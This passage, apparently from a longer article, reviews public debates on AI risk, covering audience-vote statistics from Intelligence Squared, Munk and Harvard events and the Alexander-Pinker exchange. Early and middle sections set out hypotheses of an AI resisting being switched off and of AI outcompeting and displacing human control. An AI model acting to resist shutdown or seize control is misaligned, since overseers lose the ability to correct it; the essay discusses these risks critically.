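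Russell had set out his view of the risk in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about. A very capable machine would pursue its objective even at the expense of things its makers forgot to mention. It would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it could not achieve its objective once off. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was doing something wrong, and would allow it.

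Like Bostrom's argument, Russell's does not depend on the machine being conscious. Russell's remedy, a machine that learns what people want from their behaviour, is difficult because people are inconsistent, disagree with one another and often act against their own interests. If the machine became confident in a wrong conclusion about what people want, it would again have a reason to ignore them.

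Whittaker, who had worked at Google for 13 years, was the natural person to disagree with him. In 2023 she was arguing publicly that talk of extinction distracted people from what a few large companies were already doing with their data and jobs. Her view and Russell's are compatible in principle, since a badly designed system is more dangerous when nobody can restrain the company that controls it. But attention governments give to one concern can come at the expense of the other, and a minister who accepted only Whittaker's argument might regulate data and competition without ever testing whether advanced systems can be switched off.

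Intelligence Squared's summary contrasted the fear that machines could become too powerful to control with the view that the benefits "far outweigh the risks" and that engineers can build in safeguards. It left out a common position, which Russell holds, that the benefits could be enormous but the safeguards do not yet exist.

### Interviews, later events and sponsors in London

The London company's other guests from AI have included Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They also lead two of the largest efforts to build more powerful systems, so an obvious question for either man is why he is building something he thinks could be so dangerous. The usual answer is that somebody will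 build it anyway, so careful people had better get there first. That is reasonable, but every competing company can say the same, which gives them all a reason to hurry.

In January 2026 the company turned to a different question with a panel on whether Britain could become an "AI superpower". Intelligence Squared's *Can Britain Become an AI Superpower?* (2026) mentions a record £2.9 billion of investment in British AI companies in the previous year, along with worries about a bubble, energy costs and graduates leaving the country. It also cites Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to all the competitors in the AI race and so profits whoever wins. Huang had warned that Britain and other Western countries could lose that race to China through unnecessary cynicism and worry.

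Technology companies also pay for some of the London programme. "The Age to Come", made with IBM, is a year-long series of live events, podcasts, articles and videos on how new technologies will affect society, business and work. Intelligence Squared has made another series, about AI and the future of work, with Box, which sells software for storing and managing company documents. IBM and Box sell AI products to employers, so they have an interest in how people answer the questions in these series.

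Sponsorship doesn't have to spoil a discussion. IBM also hosted the 2019 debate that its own machine lost. But Intelligence Squared's services to partners include developing content and choosing speakers, and it is unclear whether the company or the sponsor has the final say over either. A sponsor could influence a series without censoring anyone, by preferring questions like "How will AI change your job?" to ones like "Should companies be allowed to build this?"

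### What an opponent adds

A good opponent knows the subject as well as the speaker does and has a reason to look for mistakes. In 2022, when Darrell West praised mobile phones for helping fishermen, Acemoglu knew the research and could explain why the phones had not replaced anyone. Few interviewers could have done that, and an interviewer at a book event also has to keep the author talking and the evening pleasant.

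An interview is better than a debate for explaining a long argument. Russell's case has several steps, and a sceptical listener will want to stop at each of them. In an American debate he would have to fit it into a short opening statement and then defend it against whatever his opponents attacked. The radio version may be shorter still. The full recording of the debate on chip controls lasts 76 minutes, and the podcast lasts 53.

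Debates also push people towards a yes or no answer. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent could argue for either side of a motion that AI is an existential threat, depending on how she reads it. In an interview she can give the number and explain where it came from, but the audience has to decide how far to trust her without hearing from a colleague who would have said 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

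## What the audience votes show, compared with the Munk Debates

In the 2016 debate on AI, support for the motion rose from 30 to 59 per cent, while opposition fell from 41 to 30 and the undecided share from 29 to 11. It would be easy to conclude that Lanier and Keen won over 29 per cent of the audience and lost nobody. But the totals show only the size of each group at the start and the end, and many different movements would produce them. Here are two, in percentages of the audience:

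| Movement between the votes | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| From undecided to for | 18 | 29 |
| From against to for | 11 | 0 |
| From against to undecided | 0 | 11 |
| Total who changed their answer | 29 | 40 |

In the left-hand column, more than a quarter of the motion's opponents switched to supporting it. In the right-hand column, nobody switched sides directly, and Lanier and Keen won every undecided voter while making some of the motion's opponents unsure. The right-hand column can't be exactly right, because the Vice reporter switched sides herself, but one voter makes little difference. If the same people voted both times, at least 29 per cent of them changed their answer. There is no useful upper limit, since the totals would fit even if everyone had changed.

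The organisers could presumably settle this by matching the two answers from each keypad. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched answers in this way for a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

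Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Of these, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The share putting the risk at 40 per cent or more rose from 57 to 65 per cent, but that change alone does not show that 35 people changed their estimates.

In the matched answers, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that experts find the case weak, but the newcomers' estimates clearly shifted more. Soares was the speaker and an author of the study, so some attendees may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing him.

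### Objections to the 2016 result

A side that starts ahead has less room to gain. This mattered a good deal when Project Debater started with 79 per cent, but it doesn't explain much of the result here. Rothblatt and Hughes started with 41 per cent, so they could have gained up to 59 points, but they lost 11.

Ticket buyers also differ from the general public. Vice described the 2016 audience as largely white and middle-aged. At the Harvard event, 93 per cent agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, but people who attend a talk about extinction are probably already more worried than most.

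The swing partly corrects for an audience's starting opinions because it compares the audience with itself. An audience can start with unusual opinions and still respond to arguments much as other people would. But people who pay to hear both sides may be unusually willing to change their minds, and then the swing would exaggerate how much the same debate would move everyone else.

Two further complaints come from a report published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes directed. The report's writer attended the debate and thought Hughes and Rothblatt had the better arguments. The institute therefore had an obvious interest in explaining away the result, but the complaints are reasonable. One is that the word "Don't" in the motion confused people. Somebody who distrusted AI might have pressed "against" at first, realised the mistake during the debate,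 and pressed "for" at the end, which would count as a conversion. Donvan had warned the audience about the wording, but some people may have missed the warning.

The other complaint is that voters can game the rule by misstating their first view. A supporter of the motion who votes against it before the debate and for it afterward seems to have changed sides. Both camps can do this, so some of the false votes would cancel out.

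Lanier and Keen probably did win under the rule, even if some first votes were wrong and the true margin was smaller. The two swings were 40 points apart. Every 1 per cent of the audience who favoured the motion but first voted against it would add one point to Lanier and Keen's gain and one point to their opponents' loss. To turn a tie into the announced result, a net fifth of the audience would have had to give the wrong first answer, by mistake or on purpose, which seems unlikely.

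### The Munk Debate on existential risk

The closest comparison is a debate that the Munk Debates held at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023 (Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*). The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", so the speakers had to argue about the subject that the four debaters of 2016 had mostly avoided. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer in Montreal, argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped organise that spring's open letter calling for a pause. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute.

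Mitchell had already debated a similar motion on a Munk podcast in February 2021, with Stuart Russell as her opponent. CHAI, Russell's own research centre, reported in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) that he argued "the quest for true AI" was one of the great existential risks of the time. Munk Debates' *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate* contrasts his worry about machines without an off switch with the view that AI was nowhere near human understanding and might never reach it. It reports no audience vote.

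Before the 2023 debate, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four speakers for The Hub, a Canadian news site. Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might get hold of a very capable system that obeys its owner. Or AI might outcompete people. Companies with AI chief executives would beat companies without them, armies and governments would face the same pressure, and eventually people would be neither needed nor in control.

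The competition argument assumes that AI becomes better than people at nearly all work, including making decisions. Competition could then lead each company or country to hand over control, even if everyone would prefer that nobody did. The argument does not require malice or a sudden breakthrough.

LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He said that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe, before anyone had built one. He expected engineers to start with systems less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and improve them gradually. They would build machines without the desire to dominate that evolution gave to chimpanzees but not to orangutans. If human-level AI could not be made safe, he said, nobody would build it, just as governments had given up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets.

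That last step is doubtful, because a company can profit from an AI system long before anyone knows whether its successors will be safe. And if Russell is right, a machine can resist being switched off without any desire to dominate. LeCun also conceded in the interview that the language models of the day were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if companies could scale them up to human level. This didn't worry him, because he thought they lacked essential components, and he bet that better designs would replace them within five years. He had a safer design in mind but had not built it. Language models still dominate the field in late 2026, so anyone who expects them to reach human level has a reason to worry by LeCun's own account.

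Bengio had changed his mind after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4. He thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away, said he was uncertain, and particularly emphasized the risk of people misusing it. Mitchell did not expect superhuman AI in the foreseeable future. She called the fears ungrounded speculation and said they distracted from present harms such as misinformation and bias. She also thought a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to understand what people want. But a machine could understand what people want without caring about it.

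The opponents of the motion therefore disagreed about whether the dangerous kind of AI was close, as Hughes and Rothblatt had disagreed about jobs in 2016. The motion also did not define "threat". LeCun expected engineers to solve the problem, and a listener who agreed with him could vote against the motion for that reason, or for it because the problem was not yet solved.

### Who won in Toronto

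Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Early accounts reported final support of 61 per cent, but Munk Debates published a figure of 64 per cent, a three-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

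The Toronto audience moved by only three points, which is too little to say with much confidence which way opinion shifted. People who felt strongly, or who had enjoyed seeing their side do well, may have been more likely to answer the email. Even if 500 people chosen at random had replied, sampling error alone would have been about four points in either direction. Three wrong first votes in every hundred would also have been enough to produce the win, compared with twenty in New York.

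The starting position matters more here than it did in New York. If each side had converted a tenth of the people who disagreed with it, Bengio and Tegmark would have gained 3.3 points, lost 6.7 and ended at about 64 per cent, which is the published result. The swing is therefore what we would expect if the two sides had been equally persuasive.

People who thought the motion had won could point out that nearly two-thirds of the voters still supported it. Munk Debates (2023) itself circulated a headline from The Hub that said AI posed an existential threat "according to Munk Debates crowd, although a few were persuaded otherwise". The accompanying notice said that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, which confuses the net shift with the number of people who changed their minds. The totals would have been the same if 20 per cent had gone one way and 17 per cent the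 other.

### What the winning sides did differently

Researchers have used the transcripts and votes of Intelligence Squared US to study what persuades an audience. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) covers 108 debates from September 2006 to September 2015. For each side, the researchers picked out the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponents'. In a debate about whether millennials stood a chance, for example, one side's words included "debt" and "boomer", and the other's included "volunteer" and "economy". The researchers then measured how much each side used its own words and its opponents' words once the discussion began.

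They also looked for points that first came up in the discussion, meaning new words that the opposing side then used at least twice. Winners took up more of these points from their opponents than losers did. Annotators read a sample of 50 and found that opponents had challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in 7. In another 13, the word did not refer to a shared point, so the measure is rough. Still, the pattern suggests that winners spent more of the discussion answering the other side.

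With these measures, Zhang and colleagues could predict the winner in up to 65 per cent of debates, when guessing would be right about half the time. Laughter and applause predicted the winner in 60 per cent, and the amount each side talked did not help. The study left out three tied debates, although Donvan had said that there had been only one. In 30 per cent of debates, the two sides' swings were less than 10 points apart. The 40-point gap in the 2016 debate was therefore large, and Toronto's six-point gap would have been among the closest 30 per cent.

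*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) tried to separate what debaters said from how they said it. It used 118 debates, mostly the same ones. Its model divided each debate into topics and inferred whether each topic was strong or weak for each side. In a debate on the death penalty, the execution of innocent people was a strong topic for abolition, even when the other side raised it. Features of language alone, such as questions, emotional words and hedging, predicted the winner in 66 per cent of debates. Adding the strength of the topics raised this to 74 per cent, a gain of about nine debates.

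The model learned which topics counted as strong partly from which sides won, so its ratings could be circular. Wang and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the topics without knowing the results. The raters judged 44 per cent of the winners' topics strong and 30 per cent of the losers'. That is fairly good evidence that content matters, but neither study could test whether the winning arguments were true, and a strong topic can support a false conclusion. Lanier's topics may simply have been easier to win with than Rothblatt's.

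### Other organisers' debates on AI

Other organisers have held similar events, but often without the two audience votes. In February 2026, Doha Debates held a town hall with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, the transhumanist Max More and Nabiha Syed, who runs the Mozilla Foundation. Doha Debates' *Is humanity ready for the intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that the discussion started from the assumption that superintelligence was possible and focused on whether ethics and institutions could keep up. This let the speakers skip the argument that divided LeCun and Mitchell. Doha Debates lists no vote, and one would have been hard to hold with three speakers and no fixed sides.

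The Dallas debate of 9 September 2026 was more political. Joe Allen, an ally of Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, faced Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. The event was called Forum, and its host, according to Gizmodo, was a new right-wing group called The Foundation. Allen compared AI systems to immigrants who would take American jobs. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, described the audience as a "hard-right crowd". A vote by that audience would mean little without a count of its views before the debate, because many of its members probably already had the fear of immigration that Allen's comparison drew on.

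Some speakers appear repeatedly. *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco* brought together Jaron Lanier, from the 2016 debate, and Nicholas Carr, from the tied 2015 debate. They faced the head of the AI search company Perplexity and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in front of 900 people.

### Alexander and Pinker on live debate

In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks AI might well cause human extinction, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on the subject. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complicated issue to two answers, reward put-downs, encourage displays of dominance and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one, a Munk Debate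 on whether humankind's best days lay ahead. Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate, and Pinker found the evening unedifying even though his side won.

The transcript studies partly support him. Zhang and colleagues found that winners got more laughter during the discussion. But in both studies, laughter and applause predicted the winner somewhat less well than the researchers' main measures, so put-downs don't fully explain who wins. The Harvard and Toronto figures show that Pinker's complaint about the audience is harder to answer.

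In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates were "confrontational and bad for truth-seeking". He said he had wanted one anyway because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable, and he wanted to read it to him on stage and watch him try to defend it. He did much the same in the letter, quoting Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 about whether AI would keep improving and comparing them with what had happened since.

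This is a respectable case for live debate, because an awkward question is harder to ignore in front of an audience than in writing. But it is an argument for cross-examination, which doesn't need a vote at the end. Writing also helps hold people to account, because readers can check the quotations and the person quoted has time to answer properly. Pinker took seven weeks over his next reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which takes about 52 minutes to read. But far fewer people will finish it than would have watched the two men argue for an hour.

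Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in which Rand judges the exchange, notes that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous, want it regulated and oppose a ban. A for-and-against vote might have hidden this agreement. The science communicator Liv Boeree has tried a format, which she calls experimental, that could reveal it. In *Anti-Debate*, Boeree (2026) describes an event at which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball first held a conventional debate on AI regulation. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own, and the two looked for proposals both could accept. The format addresses Pinker's complaint about forced choices, but it depends on speakers being willing to concede points in public.

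Debates may still be worth holding for people who would never read either man's letters. The newcomers at Harvard moved the most, and most had probably never heard the arguments at length. Newcomers are also the least able to come up with objections themselves, so it is more important that someone on stage knows them.

### Press coverage and policy

Press coverage of the debates has usually been brief. Politico's *Playbook PM* gave the 2026 debate on work two sentences and a list of people spotted in the audience, several of them journalists. The Dallas debate drew attention for Allen's phrase "algorithmic immigrants", the sort of line Pinker had in mind. Some of the Toronto coverage was not independent, because Griffiths moderated the Munk Debate and was also executive director of The Hub.

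There is much less sign of an effect on policy. Nobody seems to have traced a law or a company's decision to any of these debates, and a few hundred people changing their votes would not normally change a government's policy. The British government announced its AI safety summit on 7 June 2023, before both the Munk Debate and the London panel on existential risk, so neither event could have prompted the decision to hold it, even though the summit took place a little over four months after the first and five weeks after the second.
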